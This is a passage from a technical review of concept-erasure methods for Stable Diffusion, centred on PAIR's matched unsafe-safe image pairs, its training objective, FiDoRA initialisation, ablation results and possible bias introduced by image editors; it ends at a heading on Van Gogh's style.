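On this scale, Co-Erasing's average safety rate across the seven kinds of content was 34.5%, against 35.0% for the unedited model. The rate drops both when harmful content survives and when a picture loses its subject, so we can't tell from the average alone which of these happened. Either way, the large gains reported in the Co-Erasing paper for nudity did not carry over to harmful content in general.

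The new scale is lenient in other ways, since it counts partly unsafe pictures towards the safety rate. On one set of nudity prompts, example-based guidance reached 97.2%, with safe pictures contributing 73.9 points and partly unsafe ones 23.2. The relevance requirement is also easy to meet, since a picture of a clothed stranger in an entirely different scene would count as both safe and relevant.

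## Making matched pairs of unsafe and safe images

Kim and colleagues' method, PAIRed Erasing (PAIR), trains on unsafe-safe pairs, as VisualErase does. The model generates the unsafe image, and an image editor makes a safe copy by removing or neutralising only the target attribute. The person, pose, background and lighting should stay the same. The unmatched safe images in Bi-Erasing would not meet this definition of a pair.

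### What counts as the safe version

The safe version depends on the concept. For nudity, Kim and colleagues consider a clothed subject the most natural counterpart, so the editor adds clothes and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. For Van Gogh's style, the editor repaints the picture in a general style. For an object, the editor removes it and fills the gap.

Some images fit this definition better than others. The prompts that Kim and colleagues use to test the removal of the tench, a freshwater fish, include "A man with a tench" and "A close-up photo of a tench". Removing the fish from an image of the first prompt leaves a man, perhaps with empty hands, but removing it from an image of the second leaves little except water. Removing a style can leave other parts of the artist's work in place. One of the Van Gogh prompts is "Café Terrace at Night by Vincent van Gogh", which names a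 real painting, and a faithful copy in a general style keeps Van Gogh's composition. Whether that counts as successful erasure depends on whether the aim is to remove his brushwork or to stop the model from imitating his paintings.

A broad concept may need several kinds of pair. In *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) found violence too varied to remove with a single adapter (a small set of added weights). They split it into blood, suffering, guns and horror, trained an adapter for each, and merged the four.

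### Why the two images have to match

Park and colleagues used matched pairs two years before PAIR, in a method called DUO. An unsafe picture also contains harmless content, such as the forest behind a nude woman. Co-Erasing handles this problem with a filter, while matched pairs add a copy of the picture in which the woman is dressed, to show which content should be kept.

SalUn may be an example of this problem. Earlier tests found that it removed nudity well but damaged image quality. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that SalUn preserved non-target parts of the body worst of the methods compared. The paper's explanation is that SalUn learns nudity from sets of unsafe images and comes to associate the whole human body with it. This result suggests that matched pairs help but doesn't test it directly, because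 SalUn differs from the other methods in more than its training images.

Park and colleagues used SDEdit to make each safe image from the finished unsafe one. SDEdit adds some noise to the image and then removes it, while guidance steers the result away from "naked" and, where possible, towards "dressed". The noise leaves the coarse layout intact, so the safe image resembles the unsafe one. Generating both images from prompts that differ by one word, such as "naked" and "dressed", would be simpler, but they found that this often changed unrelated parts of the picture as well.

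The noise must break up the nude figure enough for the model to add clothing, but too much noise also removes the pose and background.

Park and colleagues contrast their pairs with those of SafeGen, a method from the same period that pairs each unsafe image with a blurred copy. Blurred copies are easy to make and keep the rough layout. But a model trained on them learns to produce blur, and Park and colleagues warn that this can harm its general ability to generate images.

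### The pipeline for nudity

Kim and colleagues start by generating 1,100 images with Stable Diffusion v1.4, from prompts such as "A photo of a nude person". They generate the unsafe version first because this gave more consistent results than starting from a safe image and adding the unsafe concept. ImageGuard, a classifier built on a multimodal language model, checks that each image shows nudity. It rejects 27, leaving 1,073.

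Kim and colleagues next make the safe copies with an instruction-based editor, a model that changes an image according to a written request. They use RealEdit for nudity and ICEdit for styles and objects. RealEdit's developers trained it on 48,000 examples from Reddit, where users had asked for changes to their pictures and other people had made the edits by hand (*REALEDIT*, 2025).

Finally, they compare the two images in each pair and drop the 73 least similar pairs, which leaves exactly 1,000. Since this is a round number, they probably chose to keep the 1,000 most similar pairs rather than set a minimum similarity.

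This last filter removes edits that changed too much, so it misses those that changed too little. If the editor returned a nude image untouched, the pair would get a perfect similarity score. Running ImageGuard on the safe copies would find such failures. If that check was run, it rejected nothing, because 1,100 minus 27 minus 73 is already 1,000. The similarity filter may also affect the choice of clothes, because a long coat changes more of the picture than a swimsuit and so lowers the similarity more.

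ImageGuard is also the main tool for checking whether the finished model still draws nudity. Any kind of nudity it fails to detect would therefore be missing from both the training set and the final count. The effect on the training set is probably small, because ImageGuard rejected only 2.5% of the images.

Making the pairs takes about 83 minutes on one graphics card, or roughly five seconds per finished pair. The erasure training that follows takes about 24 minutes, so making the pairs takes up more than three quarters of the total time. That is a modest amount of time for one concept, although a closed-form edit takes less than a minute. At the same rate, making pairs for 100 concepts would take about 138 hours, or nearly six days.

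### How many pairs are enough

Kim and colleagues repeated the nudity experiment with sets of different sizes. The table gives SSIM multiplied by 100.

| Pairs | ASR | FID | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.67% | 17.09 | 75.78 |
| 500 | 3.33% | 17.20 | 74.90 |
| 1,000 | 2.67% | 16.93 | 75.11 |
| 10,000 | 2.33% | 17.19 | 75.05 |

Even 100 pairs gave a slightly lower ASR than ESD's 8.00%. Most of the improvement came between 100 and 500 pairs. The percentages fit a test of 300 images. If that was the test size, going from 500 to 1,000 pairs removed two more nude images, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 removed one more. Image quality and consistency hardly depended on the number of pairs. A user in a hurry could therefore make 500 pairs in about half the time and lose very little.

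Kim and colleagues conclude that the contrast within each pair matters more than the volume of data. The results for the smaller sets support this, but the last row, for 10,000 pairs, is weaker evidence than it seems. Every run used their standard recipe of 1,000 training steps with one pair per step, so the run with 10,000 pairs trained on at most 1,000 of them. The rest affected only the adapter's starting weights, which are calculated from every pair. The experiment shows that a short run doesn't need 10,000 pairs, but a longer run might still benefit from them.

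### What happens when the pairs are bad

No automatic editor gets every picture right, so Kim and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of the 1,000 pairs and trained on the full set as before.

| Corrupted pairs | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 2.67% |
| 250 | 3.33% |
| 500 | 4.67% |
| All 1,000 | 11.33% |
| Original model, no erasure | 51.00% |

The method tolerates a fair number of bad pairs. With a quarter of them corrupted, the test detects about two more nude images in 300. Adding bad pairs to good ones still does some harm. Training on 500 good pairs gave an ASR of 3.33%, and adding 500 corrupted pairs raised it to 4.67%. Removing doubtful pairs should therefore work better than keeping them to enlarge the dataset.

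Even when every pair was bad, ASR fell from 51% to 11.33%, so more than three quarters of the effect on nudity remained. Erasure should have failed almost completely if the model learned what to remove mainly from the contrast between the images. The remaining effect probably comes from the text. PAIR also trains with a written condition for the target concept and another for its safe counterpart, and bad images don't change the difference between those two.

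In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained with the text conditions alone, and ASR was 4.67%, close to the full method's 2.67%. This run still used the unsafe images, adding noise to them to get its starting latents. It did better than the run with 1,000 corrupted pairs, which suggests that training with bad visual guidance is worse than training without any.

These results concern removal only. The images are matched mainly to preserve the pose and background, which ASR doesn't measure. A corrupted set could therefore leave ASR low and still ruin the scene.

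### Changing the generator and the editor

A model trained on one editor's output might learn that editor's quirks. To test this, Kim and colleagues generated the unsafe images with SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, instead of v1.4, and edited them with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image instead of RealEdit. They erased nudity from the same model as before.

| Unsafe images from | Safe copies from | ASR | SSIM |
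|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | RealEdit | 2.67% | 75.11 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2.33% | 75.23 |
| SDXL | RealEdit | 3.00% | 75.32 |
| SDXL | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 3.00% | 75.23 |

The four ASR values differ by at most two of the 300 test images. The unsafe images evidently don't have to come from the model the user wants to edit. This is a little surprising because in Co-Erasing, real photographs worked much worse than the model's own images. SDXL's images may be closer to those of v1.4 than photographs are, or the safe copies may make the origin of the unsafe images less important.

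Kim and colleagues also tried editing the unsafe images with a deliberately weak editor, Stable Diffusion's ordinary image-to-image mode with a negative prompt. This is close to the SDEdit procedure that Park and colleagues used for DUO. ASR rose to 5.00% and SSIM fell to 74.21. That ASR is still lower than the 6.33% of RECE, the best competing method in the main comparison, but the difference is only about four images.

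A modern editor therefore helps, but the method doesn't depend on it. The weak editor's weak result is also consistent with the experiment with corrupted pairs, since the text conditions can make up for much of what a poor image lacks.

### What the editor decides for everyone

The scores barely change with the editor, but they measure only a few properties of the images. Two editors could have identical ASR and SSIM scores even if one put everybody in office clothes and the other put them in swimwear. RealEdit's developers did not design it to represent how people dress, and a user who erases nudity with PAIR accepts RealEdit's clothing choices for every later picture that the erasure affects.

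A text anchor such as "a person wearing clothes" doesn't specify the clothes, but an image has to show particular ones, and choosing them involves judgements about modesty, gender and culture. The editor may also change the body underneath, such as by making it slimmer or paler. Replacing an artistic style requires a similar choice, because no style is neutral. If VisualErase had used soft, generic oil paintings as the safe versions of Van Gogh images, its model would have learned that style instead of realism.

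An unintended change matters most when it occurs in many pairs. If the editor lightened the skin of most people it dressed, for example, skin colour would differ consistently between the unsafe and safe images, just as clothing does. PAIR's loss pushes the model along the difference between the two, so the model could learn to remove darker skin along with the unsafe content. The similarity filter would catch few of these pairs, because slightly lighter skin hardly changes the score for a whole picture.

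Kim and colleagues leave bias in the editor's safe images to future work. Studies of other editors suggest the concern is realistic. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested three open models, FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit. They used each model to apply 20 instructions to 84 portraits, one for every combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age groups, which produced 5,040 edited portraits. The instructions called for changes such as presenting the person as a senior executive or a cleaner, and none mentioned race, skin tone or gender.

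Two language models that can read images compared the edited portraits with the originals. They found lighter skin in 62% to 71% of the edits, depending on the editor. The rate was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for white people. The apparent race changed in 14% of the edits of Indian people and 1% of those of white people.

Human judges saw the same pattern, but a weaker effect. On a scale where 3 means no change and higher values mean lighter skin, the language models' average scores for the three editors ranged from 3.46 to 3.64 on a sample of 500 images. The human averages for the same images ranged from 3.18 to 3.22, about a third as far from 3. The human scores still differed significantly between racial groups. The lightening is probably real, but many of the cases counted in the 62% to 71% may be too slight for a viewer to notice.

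In an experiment with 50 occupations, Seo and colleagues found that FLUX.2-dev moved people towards the stereotypical gender for the job in 84% of cases, and Qwen-Image-Edit did so in 86%. This matters for safe images because many of the editing instructions are partly about clothes, such as formal business attire for the executive, and an editor that associates certain clothes with one gender could also alter the person wearing them.

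*A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) found little or no bias by gender or skin tone in how well most models carried out the requested edit. It did find bias in over-editing, where a model changes more than it was instructed to. Models over-edited men more than women, especially men with dark skin, and usually did worse on older faces. Over-editing is the more serious fault in a matched pair, because the safe copy should differ only in the target attribute.

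None of this measures PAIR directly. Seo and colleagues tested three editors, but not RealEdit or Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Their 84 portraits showed clothed people and can't represent everyone in each group. Anyone who makes pairs could easily check for a systematic shift before training starts by comparing skin tone, apparent age and body shape between the unsafe and safe halves of the set.

As a partial remedy, Seo and colleagues added a description of the person's visible features, such as skin tone, hair and facial structure, to each instruction for FLUX.2-dev. On a five-point scale, this reduced the score for unintended changes of race by 1.48 points for Black people and 1.23 for Indian people, but by only 0.06 for white people. It also lowered the score for making the requested change by 0.43 points. In PAIR's pipeline, that could leave more people partly undressed in the safe copy,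 and the similarity filter would let those pairs through.

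## Training a model on matched pairs

PAIR trains a small adapter on the finished pairs, using a modified version of ESD's objective. The pairs also determine the adapter's starting weights.

### Replacing the empty prompt with a safe picture

ESD's training target starts from the original model's empty-prompt prediction and moves away from whatever the target concept adds to it. Kim and colleagues keep this form but put a safe condition in place of the empty prompt. The safe condition combines a caption for the safe version, $c_a$, with the embedding of the safe image, $x_a$. The unsafe condition combines the caption $c_e$ with the embedding of the unsafe image, $x_e$. The goal becomes

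$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_e,t)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c_a,x_a,t)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c_e,x_e,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c_a,x_a,t)\big]$$

The frozen original model receives the images through IP-Adapter. The left side of the equation contains no image, so the edited model receives only text and the noisy latent. Co-Erasing, by contrast, gives the image to the edited model as well. The introduction to the PAIR paper describes injecting visual guidance into the fine-tuned network, but in the equation and the pseudocode only the frozen network receives the images.

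Collecting the terms gives a simpler form of the target:

$$(1+\eta)\,\epsilon_{safe}-\eta\,\epsilon_{unsafe}$$

Here $\epsilon_{safe}$ and $\epsilon_{unsafe}$ are the frozen model's two predictions. Kim and colleagues set $\eta$ to 7, so the target is eight times the safe prediction minus seven times the unsafe one. Because these weights add up to 1, the target matches the two predictions wherever they agree, and otherwise overshoots the safe prediction by seven times the difference between them.

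This is also the formula for classifier-free guidance at a scale of 8, with the unsafe condition in place of the empty prompt. People who use Stable Diffusion do much the same when they enter "nude" as a negative prompt. The target therefore resembles a prediction that the original model could use to generate a reasonable picture.

At generation time, though, guidance amplifies this again, as it does with ESD, so a perfectly trained model would steer away from nudity far too strongly. Training probably ends well before that point, since it lasts only 1,000 steps and changes few weights. The paper's ablations vary the layers, the adapter's size and the training order but keep $\eta$ at 7, so it is unclear how much the results depend on that value.

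### An illustration of the objective

As a toy example, suppose a noise prediction has two numbers, the first for the unsafe attribute (here, nudity) and the second for the layout. Let the unsafe prediction be $(1, 0.8)$. With $\eta=1$, the target is twice the safe prediction minus the unsafe one. If the safe prediction is the null $(0,0)$, the target is $(-1,-0.8)$, which reverses the layout along with the nudity.

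| Prediction in the safe position | Training target at η = 1 | Training target at η = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Null target (0, 0) | (−1, −0.8) | (−7, −5.6) |
| Loose text anchor (0, 0.3) | (−1, −0.2) | (−7, −3.2) |
| Nearly matched image (0, 0.75) | (−1, 0.7) | (−7, 0.4) |
| Matched image (0, 0.8) | (−1, 0.8) | (−7, 0.8) |

The push against the unsafe attribute is equally strong in every row, but only the matched image keeps the layout at 0.8. The higher setting also amplifies small mismatches more. The nearly matched image differs from the unsafe one by 0.05 in layout, and at $\eta=7$ the target is off by 0.4, eight times as much. This is a good reason to discard the least similar pairs before training.

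The example makes the null target look worse than it is, because even a prediction made with an empty prompt gets some layout from the noisy latent, except near the start of generation.

For the same reason, the safe image probably contributes less to the layout than the last row suggests. The frozen model makes both predictions from the same latent, which comes from the unsafe image, and that alone makes them match in much of the scene. The IP-Adapter embedding adds little information about where things are.

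The formula also helps explain why corrupted pairs weakened erasure without undoing it. Kim and colleagues corrupted the pairs in three ways: they put the unsafe image in both positions, put the safe image in both, or swapped the two. When both positions hold the same image, its influence largely cancels out. When the images are swapped, the visual part of the target points towards nudity, but the captions still point away from it.

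The model still preserved the scene when trained on corrupted pairs. SSIM, again multiplied by 100, was 78.12 when every pair was corrupted and 75.11 when all were good. The model trained on corrupted pairs probably scored higher because it changed the pictures less.

### The two phases

Each step of the first phase uses one pair. The autoencoder turns the unsafe image into a latent, and the algorithm adds noise at a randomly chosen level. An image encoder embeds both images. The frozen model then makes two predictions for the noisy latent, one with the safe caption and safe image and one with the unsafe caption and unsafe image. The algorithm combines them into the training target. The edited model makes a prediction from the same noisy latent and the unsafe caption alone, and the update reduces the squared distance between this prediction and the target.

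The second phase repeats the procedure without the image embeddings. The frozen model's two predictions now differ only because their captions differ.

A second phase is useful because people give the finished model a prompt but no picture. In the first phase, part of the difference between the two frozen predictions comes from details of one pair, such as a particular red dress. The edited model receives only a caption and a noisy latent, which don't always identify the dress, so its best prediction under a squared loss is an average over the possibilities. In the second phase, the target depends only on the captions and the latent, so the model can learn the difference between the captions under the conditions in which people will use it.

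The edited model responds to text in both phases, so the first phase already changes what it generates for a prompt, and that phase alone removes most of the nudity. Kim and colleagues may therefore overstate the second phase's role when they describe it as carrying the change over from visual features to the text-embedding space.

The order of the phases makes little difference. Kim and colleagues also tried choosing between the two kinds of step at random, with equal probability.

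| Order | ASR | FID | CLIP score | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images first, then text only | 2.67% | 16.93 | 25.10 | 75.11 |
| Random mixture | 2.67% | 16.94 | 25.33 | 74.70 |

The random mixture followed ordinary captions slightly better and preserved the original pictures slightly less well. When Kim and colleagues repeated the standard method with three seeds, the standard deviation was 0.08 for the CLIP score and 0.12 for SSIM. The differences in the table are about three times these standard deviations, so they may be real, but they are too small to matter much.

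### Starting from the unsafe picture

At each training step, ESD partially denoises an image, which can take dozens of passes through the network. PAIR starts with an existing unsafe image, so it can reach any noise level by adding noise once. Fine-tuning takes 7.3 minutes for 1,000 steps, or less than half a second per step.

Kim and colleagues compared the two ways of making the latent within their own method.

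| Starting latent | ASR | FID | CLIP score | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly denoised from random noise | 6.33% | 18.09 | 25.45 | 75.02 |
| Unsafe image with added noise | 2.67% | 16.93 | 25.10 | 75.11 |

Starting from the unsafe image reduces the number of nude pictures from about 19 to 8 in a test of 300. It also improves FID but slightly lowers the CLIP score. SSIM hardly changes, which is a little surprising because Kim and colleagues expected the choice of latent to preserve consistency as well as save time.

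The improvement in removal has at least two plausible causes. First, latents from the edited model contain less nudity as the erasure takes effect, so later training steps have little left to correct, while the filtered unsafe images show nudity throughout training. Second, the images match the latent only when it comes from the same pair. If the latent contains a partly formed image of one person and the embeddings describe another, the frozen model receives conflicting information. The comparison therefore tests more than how much computation denoising takes.

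### LoRA and DoRA

The edited model differs from the original only by an adapter that contains 0.05% as many weights as the model has. In the comparisons by Kim and colleagues, ESD trains 94.65% of the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes such small edits possible. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA learns the change as a product of two thin matrices:

$$W'=W_0+BA$$

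$B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where $r$ is the rank. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million entries, but a rank-4 adapter for it has only 8,000. Training usually starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the product is zero and the model behaves as before. When training ends, the developer can add $BA$ to $W_0$, so that generation takes no longer than with the original model.

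LoRA may be limited by more than its small number of trainable weights. *DoRA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats each column of a weight matrix as an arrow with a length and a direction. When a layer multiplies its input by the matrix, a column's length determines how strongly one input component affects the output, and its direction determines which output features that component affects. For example, doubling the column $(3,4)$ to $(6,8)$ changes only its length, from 5 to 10, while replacing it with $(4,3)$ changes only its direction.

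Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model of images and text on four tasks and measured how much the weight columns in each layer changed in length and direction on average. They calculated the change in direction as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the old and new columns, which gives 0.04 for the turn from $(3,4)$ to $(4,3)$. With LoRA, the two changes rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.83. When they trained all the weights, the correlation was −0.62. Full training could evidently change either length or direction without changing the other much, which was difficult with LoRA.

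Their alternative, weight-decomposed low-rank adaptation (DoRA), trains the lengths separately:

$$W'=m\,\frac{W_0+BA}{\|W_0+BA\|_c}$$

The denominator divides every column by its own length, and $m$ contains one trainable length per column, so $B$ and $A$ affect only the directions. The correlation between changes in length and changes in direction was −0.31, closer to that of full training. On eight tests of common-sense reasoning, the language model LLaMA-7B averaged 78.4% accuracy with DoRA and 74.7% with LoRA, with almost the same number of trainable weights. For the larger LLaMA-13B, the gain was only one percentage point.

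### Does turning the weights damage the scene?

Kim and colleagues apply this decomposition of weights to erasure. They measured how much the weight columns changed direction during full fine-tuning and during ordinary unlearning with DoRA, then compared these changes with SSIM and found that larger ones went with lower consistency. They conclude that an erasure method should limit changes in direction and rely more on changes in length.

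The observation is plausible but doesn't establish the cause, because a run that changes the model more will usually both rotate its weight columns further and alter more of each picture. Testing whether the rotation itself alters the pictures would require comparing edits that erase equally well but rotate the weights by different amounts.

The method also doesn't match the argument. PAIR's loss doesn't penalise rotating a column, and DoRA's main trainable matrices only rotate columns. Liu and colleagues even see it as an advantage of DoRA that it can change a column's direction a lot while changing its length little. If PAIR limits rotation at all, it does so indirectly, through the small rank, the short training and the adapter's starting weights.

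*MAP* (2025), which proposes another way to separate magnitude from direction, criticizes DoRA for treating the direction of a matrix as separate column directions. The paper finds no clear basis for this in matrix theory. DoRA can still work well in practice, but the objection is a reason not to read too much into the angle of a column.

### Choosing the adapter's starting weights

Kim and colleagues call their version FiDoRA, short for Fisher-weighted initialisation for DoRA. It initialises the adapter with the part of the original weights that matters most for the unsafe images and least for the safe ones, instead of with random numbers and zeros.

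The method is an adaptation of FILA, which Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, developed to make language models forget memorised text. Both methods measure the importance of a weight $w$ with empirical Fisher information:

$$\hat F_w(D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal L(x)}{\partial w}\right)^2$$

The derivative is the rate at which the loss on example $x$ changes when the weight $w$ changes. Squaring it removes the sign, and the formula then averages the squares over the data set $D$. A high value means that small changes to the weight have a large effect on the loss for these examples.

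For each weight, FiDoRA calculates one value for the unsafe images and one for the safe images, then divides the first by the second. A weight with values of 9 and 9 has a ratio of 1 because it matters equally for both sets. A weight with values of 4 and 0.5 matters less for the unsafe images, but its ratio is 8, so it looks more specific to nudity.

Matched pairs should make this ratio more informative. A weight that helps draw faces or sofas will have similar values for both sets, because the same faces and sofas appear in both. If the unsafe set showed bedrooms and the safe set showed offices, weights for drawing beds would look specific to nudity. Even with matched pairs, a weight that hardly affects either set may get a misleadingly high ratio, because both values are tiny. A small constant in the denominator limits this.

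FiDoRA also removes part of each gradient before squaring it. It uses the formula that Liu and colleagues derived for the gradient of DoRA's directional part. For a column $v$ with gradient $g$ at the start of training, the formula reduces to

$$g-\frac{v^Tg}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

The subtraction removes the part of the gradient that would only lengthen or shorten the column. For example, if the column is $v=(3,4)$ and the gradient is $g=(5,0)$, that part is $(1.8,2.4)$, and $(3.2,-2.4)$ remains. The remainder is perpendicular to the column, so it measures sensitivity only to changes in the column's direction.

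The ratios then have to guide the choice of $B$ and $A$. With a separate importance for every weight, this problem has no direct solution and needs a slow iterative search. Cha and colleagues avoid the search by giving all the weights in a row the same importance. FiDoRA does likewise, with

$$I_i=\sqrt{\sum_j\left(\frac{\hat F^{unsafe}}{\hat F^{safe}+\delta}\right)_{ij}}$$

for row $i$, where $\delta$ is the small constant. It then looks for the adapter that minimises

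$$\big\|\mathrm{diag}(I)\,(W_0-BA)\big\|_F^2$$

FiDoRA minimizes the squared difference between the original matrix and the adapter, giving more weight to the important rows. Singular value decomposition solves this problem directly. It splits a matrix into rank-1 components ordered by size, and FiDoRA keeps the $r$ largest components of $\mathrm{diag}(I)W_0$. It then divides out the importance to return the weights to their original scale.

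For example, suppose $W_0$ has 3 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the adapter has rank 1. Without weighting, the decomposition assigns the 3 to the adapter because it is larger. If the second row is four times as important as the first, the weighted values are 3 and 8, so the adapter gets the 2 instead.

FiDoRA subtracts the adapter's starting values from the frozen matrix. If a weight in $W_0$ is 5 and the adapter starts at 2, the frozen part becomes 3. The two parts still add up to $W_0$, so the model generates the same images as before, but the 2 is now trainable and the first updates act on it.

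Kim and colleagues write that this restricts training to the weights most relevant for erasure. The restriction isn't strict, because $A$ and $B$ can move away from their initial components after the first step.

The calculation takes 17.1 minutes, more than twice as long as the fine-tuning that follows. Someone who wants a quick edit might reasonably skip it if an ordinary adapter erased the concept well enough.

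### What the language-model experiments suggest

Cha and colleagues give some evidence on when this kind of start is worth the time. They made language models forget 32 passages from their training data, combining two training losses with two kinds of starting weights. The first loss, gradient difference, raises the loss on the unwanted passages without limit while training normally on text the model should keep. The second, the inverted hinge loss, has a lower bound and makes the next most likely word replace the unwanted one. The results below are for GPT-Neo 1.3B with adapters of rank 16. Its perplexity on general text was 11.5 before the edit, and lower is better.

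| Training loss | Starting weights | Passes over the data | Perplexity after forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | Standard LoRA | 19.3 | 31.8 |
| Gradient difference | FILA | 7.8 | 54.5 |
| Inverted hinge | Standard LoRA | 20.0 | 14.9 |
| Inverted hinge | FILA | 13.0 | 14.7 |

FILA sped up forgetting with both losses, but with the unlimited loss it also made the damage worse. A better start therefore helps only if the objective has a sensible minimum. PAIR's objective is safer in this respect because it is the squared distance to a specific target, where it reaches its minimum. But with $\eta$ at 7 the target is extreme, so an efficient start may make it more important to stop training early.

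The importance scores also rely on an inaccurate Fisher estimate. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes VILA, a successor to FILA that corrects it. Fisher information is meant to measure how much the gradient varies between examples, but the average squared gradient measures this only if the gradients average zero. For example, gradients of 3 and −3 have the same average square as gradients of 3 and 3, although only the first pair varies. FiDoRA uses the uncorrected average, so it may rank some weights wrongly. A useful experiment would compare the erased model's pictures with and without the correction.

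### Which layers to change

PAIR attaches its adapters only to the cross-attention layers, whereas Gandikota and colleagues preferred to train the other layers when erasing nudity with ESD. Kim and colleagues tested both choices with FiDoRA at rank 4.

| Layers with adapters | ASR | FID | CLIP score | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 0.67% | above 21 | 24.35 | 70.66 |
| All except cross-attention | 2.00% | 21.39 | 24.60 | 70.48 |
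| Cross-attention only | 2.67% | 16.93 | 25.10 | 75.11 |

Changing only cross-attention gives much better pictures and slightly weaker removal. In a test of 300 images, the ASR values correspond to two, six and eight nude pictures, and the difference between six and eight could easily be due to chance. SSIM drops by about 4.5 points, which is far more than it varies between seeds.

The results support the conclusion that editing cross-attention does less damage than editing the other layers. Kim and colleagues also present them as support for the broader idea that cross-attention is the critical place for erasure. But editing the other layers removed at least as much nudity, so those layers clearly help to produce it too. The layer test for VisualErase also suggested this. Kim and colleagues used ordinary prompts in their test, which favour an edit to the layers that process the prompt.

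Much of PAIR's consistency also comes from the choice of layers. When PAIR changed everything except cross-attention, its SSIM was 70.48, lower than ESD's 74.61 on the same prompts. Training with a matched safe image therefore doesn't guarantee a faithful scene if it changes the wrong weights. PAIR's higher $\eta$ may partly explain its lower score, since ESD's default is 1.

Adapters in all layers might be the better option for a public image service whose operator cares most about blocking nudity, even though the pictures are worse. Six fewer failures in 300 would add up over millions of requests. The case for using all layers is weaker when erasing an artist's style, because an occasional failure does less harm and most users would notice a general loss of quality.

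### How large the adapter should be

Kim and colleagues tried adapter ranks of 4, 8, 16 and 32 for erasing nudity. Higher ranks left more nudity in the pictures, even though the extra trainable weights should let the model match its target more closely. Higher ranks also improved consistency slightly, while FID stayed about the same. Kim and colleagues chose rank 4 and suggest that a small adapter forces the model to learn the main direction of erasure.

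Another possible explanation is how FiDoRA sets its starting weights. At rank 4, the adapter holds the four components with the highest weighted importance. At rank 32, it also holds 28 less important ones, and all 32 must be trained in the same 1,000 steps. The slight gain in consistency fits this explanation, because a model that has changed less usually produces images closer to the originals. Training the larger adapters for longer would show whether they erase less well or only learn more slowly.

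The best layers and rank for adapters may differ between kinds of model. Cha and colleagues found that adapters on the attention queries and values alone were often too weak to make the language models they tested forget within 20 passes. Adding adapters to the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately, helped considerably. Higher ranks brought small improvements when the models had to forget facts about a few invented authors.

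## Text and image guidance compared

Kim and colleagues tested PAIR against text-only methods and Co-Erasing, which adds images of the target concept. PAIR is their own method, so they had an interest in the result. They used Stable Diffusion v1.4 and compared only methods with published weights or settings for each task.

### Nudity on ordinary prompts

The prompts come from the collection of inappropriate requests used in earlier tests. Many don't mention nudity. One describes an assassin striking his victim, and another a man who is "fully clothed". ImageGuard detected nudity in 51% of the original model's images, while the older detector NudeNet detected it in about 30%. The table gives the results after erasure, with SSIM again multiplied by 100. SPM is a text-only method that adds a small adapter to the model.

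| Method | Guidance | ASR (ImageGuard) | ASR (NudeNet) | FID | CLIP score | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 51.00% | 29.67% | 17.56 | 26.48 | – |
| ESD | text, null target | 8.00% | 3.00% | 18.65 | 25.32 | 74.61 |
| SPM | text | 25.00% | 14.00% | 18.15 | 26.35 | 80.69 |
| RECE | text | 6.33% | 4.67% | 17.52 | 26.00 | 72.00 |
| AGE | text anchor | 8.00% | 4.33% | 24.01 | 25.20 | 71.33 |
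| Co-Erasing | text and unsafe images | 8.33% | 3.67% | 21.94 | 25.40 | 67.17 |
| PAIR | text and unsafe-safe pairs | 2.67% | 1.33% | 16.93 | 25.10 | 75.11 |

ImageGuard found nudity in 8 of PAIR's images, 19 of RECE's, 24 of ESD's, 24 of AGE's, and 25 of Co-Erasing's, assuming the test has 300 images, as the percentages suggest. Co-Erasing adds images to ESD's training objective, but in this test it removed no more nudity than ESD and preserved the scene much less well. Using images therefore can't by itself explain PAIR's lead.

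Kim and colleagues ran every method with three seeds. PAIR's average ASR was 2.56% (standard deviation 0.20) and RECE's was 6.33% (standard deviation 0.33), a difference they report as statistically significant. Their test covers variation between seeds but not between sets of prompts, and a different set could change the results more than a new seed does.

PAIR's lead over ESD in consistency is less certain. Over three seeds, PAIR's SSIM averaged 75.18 and ESD's 74.45, a difference of about two of ESD's standard deviations, which is suggestive at best with so few runs. PAIR leads AGE and Co-Erasing by about four and eight points, far too much to come from the choice of seed.

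PAIR also has the lowest CLIP score in the table, so its images match ordinary captions slightly less well than those of the other methods. Its FID is lower than the original model's, which means its images are statistically closer to real photographs. This is welcome, but it is still a change in how the model draws ordinary scenes. FID compares images with photographs, so it does not measure how well an edit preserves the original model's behaviour.

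In a separate test, MACE had the same ASR as PAIR, 2.67%. MACE doesn't use unsafe-safe pairs, so this level of removal doesn't require them. PAIR did better on the other three measures, SSIM (75.11 against 70.51), FID (16.93 against 18.36) and CLIP score (25.10 against 23.98). Applying PAIR to a model already edited with MACE cut ASR to 0.67%, or two images, but lowered SSIM to 68.11.

The methods in these comparisons differ in more than their guidance. Co-Erasing trained all of the model's weights, while ESD and AGE each trained 94.65%. That is close to the share of weights outside cross-attention, so the ESD in the table is probably ESD-u. When PAIR trained only the layers outside cross-attention, its SSIM fell slightly below AGE's, so much of its advantage over AGE in consistency may come from which layers it trains.

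### Van Gogh's style

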